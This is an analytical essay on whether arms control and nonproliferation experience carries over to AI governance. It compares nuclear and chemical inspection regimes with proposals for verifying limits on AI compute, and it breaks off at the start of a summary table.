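# Arms control and nonproliferation experience as preparation for a career in AI governance

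## The advice and the work it refers to

Some career advisers and security specialists recommend a job in arms control as preparation for a career in AI governance, which covers the rules, institutions and agreements that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. They reason that governments may limit the most powerful AI systems, that someone would then have to check whether companies and rival states comply, and that arms control specialists have done similar checks on nuclear and chemical weapons for decades. Will Aldred gave a version of the advice in 2022, and nuclear specialists have since urged their colleagues to turn to AI. Critics reply that AI differs too much from nuclear weapons for the experience to help much, or that people who want to work on AI governance can start there.

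Whether governments could copy a nuclear institution for AI is a separate question from whether a person's skills carry over from arms control to AI governance, though people in this dispute tend to confuse the two. A diplomat who spent ten years on a missile treaty might be very useful in talks about data centres even if the resulting agreement looked nothing like a missile treaty.

### Four regimes and the people who run them

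Arms control means agreements between states to limit weapons, and the work of negotiating and checking those agreements. Nonproliferation means efforts to stop weapons, or the means of making them, from spreading to more states or groups. Both depend on verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. Verification usually starts with a declaration, a party's own statement of what it holds or does, which inspectors then test. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, stress that no verification system delivers certainty. The parties seek "sufficient confidence", and how much is sufficient is a political judgement that depends on their relationship and on how much a violation would harm them.

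The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, built the most detailed system of mutual checking. In the 1970s each side relied on its own satellites and other intelligence, which diplomats call national technical means. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which both sides destroyed their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, introduced extensive on-site inspection. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

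New START, signed in 2010, was the last of these treaties. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in total, according to a fact sheet from NTI, a nuclear security organisation in Washington. The two governments exchanged data on the number, type and location of their weapons and notified each other of changes. Inspectors visited bases at short notice and compared what they found with the other side's declarations. The original START treaty counted each launcher as a fixed number of warheads, which gave only an upper limit. New START capped deployed warheads directly and let inspectors check them on site, as the Arms Control Association explains in *New START at a Glance*. A joint commission met at least twice a year to deal with disputes.

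Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the two sides made eighteen inspection visits a year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* reports that their negotiators had settled matters as small as the inspectors' right to bring flashlights and "two rolls of adhesive tape".

That work has stopped. The governments paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended both inspections and data exchanges in February 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. President Trump had turned down President Putin's offer to keep observing its central limits, and no negotiations with Russia or China have followed, Daryl Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). When the two presidents met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026,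 the three promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but announced no arms control talks and set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). American and Russian officials who entered the field after 2020 have therefore never carried out a New START inspection.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna has more work than ever. Its inspectors are international civil servants rather than employees of a rival government. Their checks are called safeguards, which Madden (2026), in *IAEA's non-proliferation safeguards and industry's role*, defines as technical measures to verify that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful activities to weapons. States declare their material and facilities. Inspectors count and measure the material, take samples, and leave seals and cameras to cover the time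 between visits. Analysts study satellite images and look for anything that does not fit the declarations.

Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states, checked more than 24,000 seals, kept nearly 1,400 cameras running and bought more than 2,800 satellite images. By the agency's own count, about 870 people work in its safeguards department, and only about 275 of them are inspectors who regularly go into the field. Verification took 14,302 days in the field in 2023, according to the IAEA, or very roughly fifty days per inspector.

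Inspectors' conclusions depend on the access a state gives them. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while the IAEA was watching mainly the material and sites that Iraq had declared. In response, the IAEA's governing board produced a model additional protocol in 1997, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities in 75 states, but for another 92 it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. Iran has kept inspectors out of everything except the Bushehr power plant, so the IAEA could reach no conclusion for 2025 about material that includes 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to a statement to its board in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026).

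The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans an entire class of weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks compliance with about 100 inspectors, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. They confirm that states destroy their stockpiles, visit chemical plants to check that they aren't producing weapons, and investigate reports of use. A member state can also request a challenge inspection of a site it suspects. Mayhew and colleagues write that regular inspections generally take place no more than three times in ten years because they cost money and interrupt production. The OPCW also limits employment to seven years, so it regularly loses experienced staff.

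The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons, but no body exists to verify compliance. Although a small support unit in Geneva helps with meetings and collects governments' reports on their own activities, it cannot carry out inspections. Specialists on this treaty work on diplomacy, national laws, laboratory security and proposals for a verification system.

The IAEA and the OPCW together have fewer than 400 inspectors. Most arms control jobs are in foreign and defence ministries, national laboratories, think tanks and campaigning organisations, and many of the people who do them have never inspected a site. "Arms control experience" can mean measuring plutonium, drafting treaty text or writing policy briefs, and some of these are better preparation than others for any particular job in AI.

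### The AI work that advocates have in mind

Much of it concerns compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Compute governance aims to steer AI development by tracking or limiting access to that power. Governments already limit some access through export controls on advanced chips. Under a stricter regime, companies might have to declare their large data centres and let outsiders check what runs in them. Such checks are the part of compute governance most often compared with nuclear inspection. In several studies of AI verification, researchers have tried to work out what the checks would involve.

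Other people work on designing international agreements: what states would have to declare, who would inspect, how much inspectors could see without learning commercial or military secrets, and what would happen after an accusation. Past treaties offer some precedent. Andersson Sundén and colleagues analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. They found that in bilateral treaties the parties inspected each other 95% of the time, whereas multilateral treaties relied on an institution's inspectors in nearly half the cases. They conclude that an AI treaty with many members would need its own inspectorate, but leave open whether such a treaty is politically achievable.

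A third kind of work is already under way and needs no treaty. Developers and government institutes test whether a model could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. To write these tests and judge the answers, they need people who know which steps in a weapons programme are hard. AI companies have begun to hire staff to think about the security consequences of their models, but the pool of qualified people is "shallow", according to Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*. All three are affiliated with a leading nonproliferation centre, which gives them some interest in the demand for such people, though they also describe employers competing for the few candidates. For this work, the companies want people who know about weapons, and a treaty lawyer may know very little about them.

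No treaty limiting the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, is in force, so anyone who trains now to verify one is preparing for something that does not exist yet. The closest diplomatic efforts have dealt with other matters. *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (The Moscow Times, 2026), which relays a South China Morning Post story, reports that in November 2026 Russia was discussing with China and the United States a mutual commitment to restrict the use of AI in nuclear arsenals. Such a commitment would govern what armed forces do with AI but would not limit what developers build. A week later, the Shenzhen summit produced a declaration that, according to Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026), covered UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and the old principle that nobody should fight a nuclear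 war. Earlier in the year, Shaw and colleagues report, negotiators at the review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty removed all language on AI from their draft text, and the conference still failed to agree on a final document.

### Jones's call to nuclear experts

Andrew Jones makes one of the clearest statements of the case in *From nuclear stability to AI safety* (April 2025), a commentary for the European Leadership Network, a London think tank on security policy. Jones starts from the fact that nuclear technology and AI are both dual-use, meaning they have peaceful as well as harmful applications. Nuclear specialists have long worked with that problem. They also know how to manage escalation, build norms between competitors and design institutions, and Jones thinks AI governance is short of this expertise.

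Jones proposes fairly concrete tasks for nuclear specialists. AI companies have published voluntary frameworks for catastrophic risks, including nuclear ones, and the specialists could explain those risks to engineers and help turn the frameworks into common standards. They could also bring company staff into policy workshops and the unofficial diplomatic meetings where experts from rival countries talk. As a parallel for export controls on AI technology, Jones points to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal group of countries that coordinate their sales of nuclear and dual-use goods. Most of the proposed work is persuasion, convening and technical explanation, with little inspection, and much of it could begin without new laws.

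Jones concedes that nuclear weapons are "totally unique" in their destructive power and that states do not control AI as they control nuclear weapons. Jones also accepts that AI is harder to contain and that no reliable tools exist for verifying limits on it. Jones calls the arguments that nuclear governance models will not work for AI "compelling", but answers that the difficulty is a reason for nuclear experts to lead rather than to stay away.

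This reply is incomplete. If the nuclear models do not fit, someone has to show which of the experts' abilities still apply to AI, and Jones mostly asserts that they do. Jones also credits global governance with preventing any further use of nuclear weapons, but many scholars would give much of that credit to deterrence, the fear of retaliation, which arms control staff do not produce. Still, the concessions are mainly about institutions and tools. They are consistent with the more modest claim that people who have negotiated with hostile governments over secret technology know things that most people in AI policy do not.

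### The argument in four premises

None of the advocates sets the argument out step by step, and the following reconstruction is not theirs. To get from the state of the world to a piece of career advice, one needs something like this:

1. Governments will make rules for AI whose observance someone must check.
2. Checking those rules will resemble checking arms agreements.
3. People with arms control experience therefore bring something to the work that engineers and general policy staff lack.
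4. An arms control job is a good way to acquire it, compared with direct entry, which means starting in an AI governance job or fellowship without first working in another field.

The first premise, the prediction about rules, is easy to accept if it covers domestic law. The European Union already has its AI Act, and export controls on chips are in place. But a regulator checking a company in its own jurisdiction can demand documents and impose fines, which is closer to supervising a bank than to inspecting a rival's missile base. The second premise, that the work resembles arms control, is strongest for an agreement between states that distrust each other, and that is the kind of rule least certain to be adopted.

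Even a close resemblance would not prove that arms control staff have something rare to offer. Engineers might learn the treaty skills in a few months, or the scarce skill might be chip design. But hiring for weapons-related tests of AI models does not depend on a treaty. A specialist in biological weapons can be valuable to an AI company this year whether or not any government ever inspects a data centre, so part of the advice could be right even if the rest is wrong.

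The comparison with direct entry involves career capital, the knowledge, skills, credibility and contacts that help a person in later jobs. It depends heavily on whether the person already has arms control experience. Jones addresses people who do, and if the first three premises hold, AI organisations have good reason to hire them. A graduate choosing between an AI fellowship and a junior arms control post, such as those the Scoville Fellowship offers in Washington, would have to spend years gaining that experience, and Jones gives no reason to think those years are better spent in arms control than in AI.

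The state of the field makes this choice harder to judge. Mayhew and colleagues warn that the ability to negotiate new nuclear agreements may fade, because there have been no formal talks for so long and the people who held the last ones are ageing. That scarcity should make veteran negotiators more valuable to anyone drafting an AI agreement. But without formal talks, a newcomer to US-Russian arms control in 2026 would learn about negotiation and inspection largely from workshops, simulations and other people's memories.

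## What verification expertise is and how much carries over to AI

A newcomer who learned verification from simulations and veterans' memories would be learning several jobs, some of which carry over to AI far better than others. Someone has to decide what to count and collect the parties' declarations. Inspectors then check a sample of what the parties declared and search for what they left out, without revealing the host's secrets. Finally, someone has to judge ambiguous evidence.

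### Counting and declaring

Nuclear inspectors count uranium and plutonium. States find it harder to get weapon-usable material than to design and assemble a bomb, according to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). The material is also rare and radioactive, so it is unusually easy to track.

Most proposals for AI count chips or the amount of calculation they perform. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) chooses computing power because electricity has too many other uses, and stored data and algorithms take up too little space. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². Developers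 keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation, so someone would have to revise these limits often. An arms controller knows that a hostile party will exploit a loose definition, but would need a machine learning researcher to identify which number matters.

A nuclear facility declares its material to the IAEA in an itemised list that gives the type, quantity, form and location of each item. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI counterparts to this list and 23 other tools that the IAEA uses for State evaluation, its roughly annual judgement of whether a country is meeting its safeguards obligations. The counterpart to the material list would be a confidential inventory of a data centre's chips, memory, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec rates its feasibility as low because no international body has the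 power to demand it. Krawec gives voluntary reporting by AI companies a medium rating because they already publish some information about their models.

The low rating applies to institutions, not to the people who know how to check an inventory against what is in the building. Those people could probably learn to do the same with chips. But Baker and colleagues also propose that companies declare how they use the chips, including their training data, code and the numerical weights of finished models. These are among a company's most valuable secrets, and checking them calls for different skills.

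### Checking a sample of 10,000 chips

Suppose a company declares 10,000 chips and inspectors cannot check them all. The IAEA's *Safeguards Technical Manual* (1982) gives a formula for this problem. *Investigation of Revised Sampling Method for on-site National Safeguards Inspection* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the same formula in simpler notation. Let N be the number of declared items, d the number missing, and β the chance of finding nothing wrong that the inspectors will accept.

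If they check n items at random, each missing item escapes with a chance of about 1 − n/N. All d of them escape with a chance of about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting that equal to β and solving for n gives:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

With β at 0.05, the inspectors have a 95% chance of picking at least one missing chip if they make this many checks:

| Chips missing out of 10,000 | Checks needed (approximate) |
|---|---|
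| 1,000 | 30 |
| 100 | 295 |
| 17 | 1,620 |
| 10 | 2,590 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

Nobody knows in advance how many items are missing, so planners assume the smallest loss that would matter. In one of the manual's examples, a fuel plant has 12,000 items that hold 20 kilograms of uranium each, and the inspectors want to detect a loss of 1,500 kilograms. A thief would have to take 75 items to reach that amount, so the inspectors check 470.

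Governments have not agreed on an equivalent threshold for chips. Baker and colleagues focus on uses of thousands of chips over several months. If the smallest loss that matters is 1,000 chips, inspectors need 30 checks. Scher and colleagues would ban any group of chips larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside monitored facilities. To notice the loss of 17 H100s, just enough to exceed that limit, inspectors would need over fifty times as many checks.

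The formula is approximate, but Krieger and Burr found in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that it overestimates the number of checks needed by at most three in the cases that matter for safeguards. The manual also shows that a cheat gains nothing by taking a little from each of several categories, provided the inspectors set each category's sample size as if the whole loss might be there. The same should hold for chips spread across several data centres.

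All of this carries over almost unchanged, but any statistician could learn it quickly. Experience probably helps more with questioning the method's assumptions. Lee and colleagues point out that the method treats all items in a category as identical and assumes that a cheat takes the same amount from each. With chips, an inspector would also have to rule out decoys and tampering. Baker and colleagues suggest using hard-to-copy identifiers and video cameras like those the IAEA uses.

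### What the sample misses

The calculation covers only chips on the list, so a company with a second, secret data centre would pass every time. Baker found that the older safeguards system repeatedly missed undeclared sites, as it did in Iraq. Each weapons programme it missed ended or was discovered before it produced a weapon. Inspectors now also use tips from national intelligence agencies, which have the spies and satellites that the IAEA lacks.

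Baker and colleagues propose several AI counterparts. Inspectors could follow random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. They could also interview staff and visit data centres during construction to look for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. Krawec recommends a public database modelled on one used at the IAEA. The IAEA's database gathers news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, and analysts confirm or discard them. Of Krawec's three main examples, only the public database has a high feasibility rating, because researchers could build it without any government's consent. Moving to AI looks like a small step for someone who has done this work at the IAEA.

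Large gaps remain, though. Companies have already sold huge numbers of chips that nobody has tracked. A state could build underground or spread its training over many small sites. It would still need many people to keep quiet. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, but those numbers may fall as AI does more of the work.

Inspecting a sample of chips also doesn't show what they computed. Inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is, but a chip looks the same whether it trained a permitted model or a banned one. Researchers have proposed rerunning random segments of a declared training run on trusted chips, comparing power use with the declared work, and recording samples of the traffic between chips. A developer might be able to fake the records, and nobody has tested these methods against a determined state. Nuclear inspection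 has no close equivalent to these methods, and most of the unsolved problems are in engineering.

### Keeping secrets and judging evidence

In nuclear arms control, the host country's representatives escort inspectors at all times. Escorts can keep an inspector out of a room, but they can't see data leaking from a chip. The AI proposals therefore rely on confidential computing, in which hardware runs an agreed program on private data and releases only the result. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic. But such hardware has a poor security record. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who used a laptop to break a certified Intel security module in 2020.

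*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) suggests a neutral data centre that rival states would build and guard together. Companies would send it encrypted records, which it would test without showing either side the contents. Arms controllers could help with the joint guarding and the rules of access, while computer security specialists would need to assess whether the encryption holds.

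The skill of judging evidence carries over better. IAEA analysts use it whenever a state's declarations conflict with other evidence. Baker and colleagues describe a similar series of responses for AI: ask for clarification, investigate narrowly, demand more intrusive checks, demand a temporary shutdown of the chips, and impose partial penalties. People who have handled such disputes would know how to pace these steps. But they would not know how often a compliant data centre looks suspicious, because no AI inspectorate has run long enough to find out.

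### How much preparation the researchers expect

Baker reviewed nonproliferation treaties, the American-Russian limits on weapons, and test bans. About 300 sensor stations verify the test bans by detecting sound waves and airborne particles from explosions. The review drew mainly on a textbook, treaty texts, negotiators' accounts, and reports by the IAEA and NTI. In each group, the strongest verification system had no known major failure. This result is weaker than it sounds because those systems faced few known attempts at serious cheating, and undetected cheating would not be in the record.

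Baker concluded that two preparations would reduce the foreseeable problems of AI verification to a level that states had managed before. Engineers would have to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets. Governments would have to set up a limited system early, with powers they could extend later, since the strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones.

The two large reports of 2025 are more specific. For one of them, Harack and colleagues combined a literature review with informal discussions across several disciplines, and deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, for instance that dispersed training works well and that a treaty would cover military secrets. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Separate monitoring devices might take only several months of focused work. New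 security features inside the chips would take years to reach enough data centres, and detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would remain very hard to verify even then.

Baker and colleagues started from an IAEA framework, reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts. They describe six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features in the chips, and two use external devices that record network traffic or physical signals such as power use. The other three, which rely on people, are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. States could start the personnel layers with little preparation. They could probably still get around the technical layers until researchers made substantial progress, and precise monitoring might require making and installing millions of devices, one for every chip.

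The people who made these estimates have not built the systems, and in both reports the estimates depend on serious investment. The reports also differ on people as a source of evidence. Baker and colleagues think each personnel layer could in principle cover every part of the task, though they call its effectiveness unclear. Harack and colleagues consider such methods too unreliable for an agreement to depend on them alone.

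Arms control specialists studied the question using their own data in April 2026, when the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University held a two-day research sprint for about 60 professionals, early-career researchers and students. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that inspectors from international institutions were eight to nine times as likely to use remote monitoring as inspectors from rival states. For AI, they recommend continuous monitoring, with site visits when something looks wrong. Unusual computing activity would trigger some visits automatically, because states rarely demand a challenge inspection of a country with a powerful protector.

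In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the verification provisions of 31 agreements from 0 to 100. The original START treaty scored 58.69 and the Biological Weapons Convention 18.82. Agreements on high-risk weapons averaged about 14 points more than the rest, but the team thinks political conditions explain the exceptions better than the danger of the weapons does. The team chose the weights itself, so the exact scores mean little. It expects AI agreements to rely on reporting duties and triggers, since deep access to systems and training data would be much harder to get. Schwab, at the same sprint, describes AI as lacking "adequate physical inspectability", which seems too strong for the chips but about right for what they compute.

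### Whether better checks expose too much

Solving these problems one at a time may not work. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative*, an article on the security website War on the Rocks, that progress on one can make another worse. To learn whether a training run stayed under a limit, a monitor might ask for chip inventories and network records. A rival could use the same records to work out how quickly the inspected country could mobilise its computing power and which sites do military work. The inspected country therefore hands over less, the monitor becomes less certain and asks for more, and opponents of the agreement use the doubt to demand a stricter standard. Better analysis would catch more cheating but also reveal more secrets, including from old records.

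Nuclear history gives this some support. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a complete test ban, but the United States wanted seven. Inspectors could tell a test from an earthquake, but they would also have opportunities to spy. The talks failed, and the treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive checks.

The superpowers later accepted far more intrusion in the missile treaties, which also limited what inspectors could see. At Votkinsk, the Americans could learn a good deal about compliance from the factory gate. Verification has gone worse in biology, partly because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons, and inspecting it can expose commercial secrets. Daley places AI data centres between missiles and biotechnology.

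It seems better to treat counting the chips in a building and finding out what they computed as separate problems. The first is fairly close to counting missiles, and states have accepted that kind of exposure before. The second is closer to inspecting the fermenter, and there Daley's cycle could well defeat an agreement. Daley's remedy is to design monitoring so that the host can check what the other side collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have reduced such leaks in six narrow tasks, but it is still conjecture whether the approach would hold against a state.

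Daley also wants rivals to test equipment together before they negotiate. An international group of scientists did this for two decades before the 1996 test ban treaty. Arms control veterans know how to run such exercises, though for AI they would have to work much faster.

### Who could do the work

Naci Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports on a Berkeley workshop where about 40 people planned verification technology for AI treaties. Cankaya's list of wanted skills begins with ten kinds of engineer and scientist, including cryptographers, data-centre networking engineers, hardware security specialists and people who build equipment for high-frequency trading. The list mentions "arms control and treaty verification veterans" once, under policy and diplomacy, alongside diplomats and people who know the Chinese AI world.

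The workshop aimed to get devices built, which partly explains the list. But Baker and colleagues also say that computer security research experience will be "especially useful" for the technical work, and the backgrounds they give for their interviewees do not include arms control. The report by Harack and colleagues has 27 authors, two of whom list a nonproliferation or peace research institute as their affiliation. An inspectorate might struggle to hire the engineers it needs. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

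Arms controllers are used to planning for deception organized by a government, which engineers often are not. Many of the computer security experts whom Baker and colleagues interviewed said that treaty verification involves different threats from the ones they usually plan for. They normally trust somebody, such as the chip designer or the cloud provider, but under a treaty a government could order all of these companies to deceive the inspectors together. Anyone who has worked on safeguards or a missile treaty expects this, and also knows that inspectors can ask to visit the site.

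The value of arms control experience may depend on how soon an agreement comes. If states had several years to prepare, engineers would do most of the work and a few veterans could advise them. If a crisis produced an agreement next year, the verification devices would not be ready, and verifiers would have to rely mainly on interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence and visits to buildings. Arms control veterans already know how to do much of that.

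## The objection that AI is not like nuclear weapons

The preceding sections assume that governments would limit AI in roughly the way they limited weapons. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who specialise in military technology, think governments shouldn't try. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they oppose an AI version of the IAEA, an idea proposed by the heads of both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They argue that AI has too many uses, that nobody can withhold what is needed to build it, and that its strategic value is a matter of degree.

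Horowitz and Kahn write about institutions and do not discuss careers.

### Too many uses

Governments fear one use of nuclear technology above all others. Reactors supply less than a tenth of the world's energy, and debates about nuclear power tend to become debates about bombs. AI can be useful in almost any area, from bank lending to weapons testing, and existing institutions already govern most of these areas. Horowitz and Kahn would rather strengthen those institutions than create a new one. They point to models such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which set standards for things that many people may own and use.

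*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) points out that nuclear work also has a line between civil and military uses. The United States has energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which receive reactor fuel and agree not to enrich uranium themselves. They don't need to enrich it because a power station never needs bomb-grade material. AI has no such line, since a system that helps chemists find a drug could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

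The line between civilian and military nuclear technology is less natural than this suggests. A centrifuge plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb-grade uranium if its operators keep feeding the product back through, which is one reason Iran's highly enriched stock worries inspectors. Negotiators had to choose where to draw the line, and the IAEA then had to check that states complied.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a size threshold for regulating AI. Only about one chip in 400,000 is an advanced AI chip, so rules for those chips would affect very few businesses. But the rules would single out large projects whether or not they were harmful, and Klyman and Piliero seem right that no simple test will distinguish harmful projects from harmless ones.

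### Chips and uranium

Horowitz and Kahn also say that AI lacks an excludable input, meaning something that a technology needs and suppliers can withhold. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works because nobody can build a bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium. The nearest equivalent for AI is advanced chips, but they expect Chinese companies to learn to make those eventually.

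Belfield thinks chips may be easier to control than nuclear goods. Each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies. Taiwan's TSMC, for instance, relies on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Unlike plutonium, which stays usable in storage, chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country that loses access to new ones cannot rely on a stockpile for long.

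But these figures compare chips with nuclear equipment, not with uranium, and they show only how easily governments can control the first sale. After that, chips are harder to track. Inspectors can detect tiny traces of nuclear material, as Afina and Lewis (2023) emphasise in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, but a crate of chips gives off nothing comparable. Belfield judged in 2024 that little smuggling was taking place. A year later, Horowitz and Kahn cited reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China.

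A developer can also make up for a shortage of chips by training a model on a stronger model's answers, which engineers call distillation. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026), an unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation has no counterpart in uranium enrichment, because nobody can enrich uranium by studying someone else's.

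The number of chips a given task needs keeps falling too. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If the whole saving came from needing fewer chips, a job that occupies 10,000 chips today would need about 770 next year, 60 the year after and five the year after that. Five is well under the limit of 16 chips that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored sites. The number of chips needed actually falls more slowly because chips also get better and cheaper, and the estimate concerns running models rather than training them.

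Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* explains why this matters more for some policies than for others. A government may want to monitor the frontier, where training the best model costs more every year. Or it may want to keep one fixed ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox, away from everyone who might abuse it. That ability may require a world-class computing cluster at first, but only a gaming laptop a couple of years later. Toner imagines that the uranium needed for a bomb had kept shrinking until the traces in ordinary soil were enough, so that inspectors had to watch everyone with a large plot of land.

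A deal between the United States and China about the largest training runs could rely on chip controls for some years. Belfield expects the biggest run of 2030 to need five gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power plants supply. The same controls would do little to stop a terrorist from getting last year's model. Horowitz and Kahn's objection is right about that kind of misuse, but it is too sweeping when applied to frontier models.

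### Advantage by degrees

A single old, crude nuclear weapon changes how every other state treats its owner. Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI is more like aircraft carriers or electricity, because its value depends on how good it is and how much of it a country has.

This objection is a better argument against copying nonproliferation than against copying arms control. Nonproliferation aims to keep a state from getting its first bomb, whereas New START limited the arsenals of two countries that already had thousands. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) complains that people who apply nuclear history to AI often conflate the kinds of verification these two goals require. An agreement between rivals who both already have powerful AI would be more like New START than like IAEA safeguards.

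Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might be an exception because it could give whoever built it first a lasting lead. They set this idea aside as ambiguous and unproven, but many supporters of an AI treaty, including Scher and colleagues, have that case in mind.

If AI turned out to be all-or-nothing, it would resemble the bomb more closely, but it would also be harder to limit by agreement. Daley points out that some Cold War agreements rested on rough parity and on each side's acceptance that the other could destroy it. A state that expected a decisive lead from AI would have little reason to let anyone monitor its progress. Daley thinks a deal is most plausible while neither side can be sure that a temporary lead would last.

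AI also changes faster than any weapon arms controllers have dealt with. Mallory Stewart, President Biden's assistant secretary of state for arms control, says in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* that nuclear weapons programmes evolve but the weapon's underlying capacity does not.

### Companies in the lead, governments in disagreement

Governments built the first nuclear weapons and have kept control of them, with no equivalent of a public release. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable AI models built by companies in 2023 and two built by governments. In the United States, the president alone can order a nuclear launch. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares this with the power of a company head to release a model that could harm millions of people, but notes that the harm would come later, through people who misuse the model.

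Arms control has some experience with private firms. OPCW inspectors visit commercial chemical plants, and the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for what their companies do in space. Klyman and Piliero suggest a similar rule for AI, which would give governments a reason to supervise their developers, whoever owns the data centres.

The lack of agreement about the danger may be a bigger obstacle. In *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (2023), the nonproliferation specialist Ian Stewart argued that states built nuclear safeguards because they agreed on the threat, and that nobody had yet established a credible path from AI to catastrophe. Afina and Lewis, who also come from arms control research, went further and said there was no hard scientific evidence of such a risk.

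That was in 2023, and OpenAI has since reported, in a passage Toner quotes, that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The evidence has improved, but governments have not reached agreement, and Ian Stewart's point about the order of events still holds.

### What carries over when the analogy fails

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, examined how researchers use the comparison. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language works that drew lessons for AI from nuclear history or policy, then checked those works' references. The search found 43 works, on subjects ranging from the first years after the discovery of fission to liability for reactor accidents.

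Many of these works never proposed copying a nuclear institution. Some borrowed concepts, as when Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power deters a rival's bid for dominance by being able to sabotage it. Others took warnings from failures such as the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and a plan that locked in one country's lead in AI might fail for the same reason. Researchers also used the period to show that governments had once seriously considered ideas as bold as an international monopoly over dangerous nuclear work.

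None of these uses requires AI to resemble nuclear weapons closely, and it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. But Hatz left out works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case in enough depth, as well as works that made no recommendations for AI. These criteria would exclude many works that simply reject the analogy. The review shows what people who find the comparison useful gain from it, but it cannot show how often the comparison misleads them.

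Daley calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic," meaning that arms control offers ways to think about what inspectors can observe, what sensitive information their access exposes and how much uncertainty a government will accept, even if the two races have different stakes. Panda co-wrote a critical essay on the AI-nuclear analogy in *Foreign Affairs*, but he still recommends nuclear verification experience to people working on AI. Panda and McKeon think the main obstacles to verification have always been political, and that engineers will need help to turn technical methods into agreements and durable institutions. Both men have worked on nuclear weapons, so they are vouching for their own field.

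Each difference between AI and nuclear weapons lowers the value of some arms control skills but does not affect others. The judgements in this table are inferences from the arguments above, since nobody seems to have measured how former arms controllers perform in AI jobs.

| How AI differs | Skill that loses value | Skill that keeps its value |
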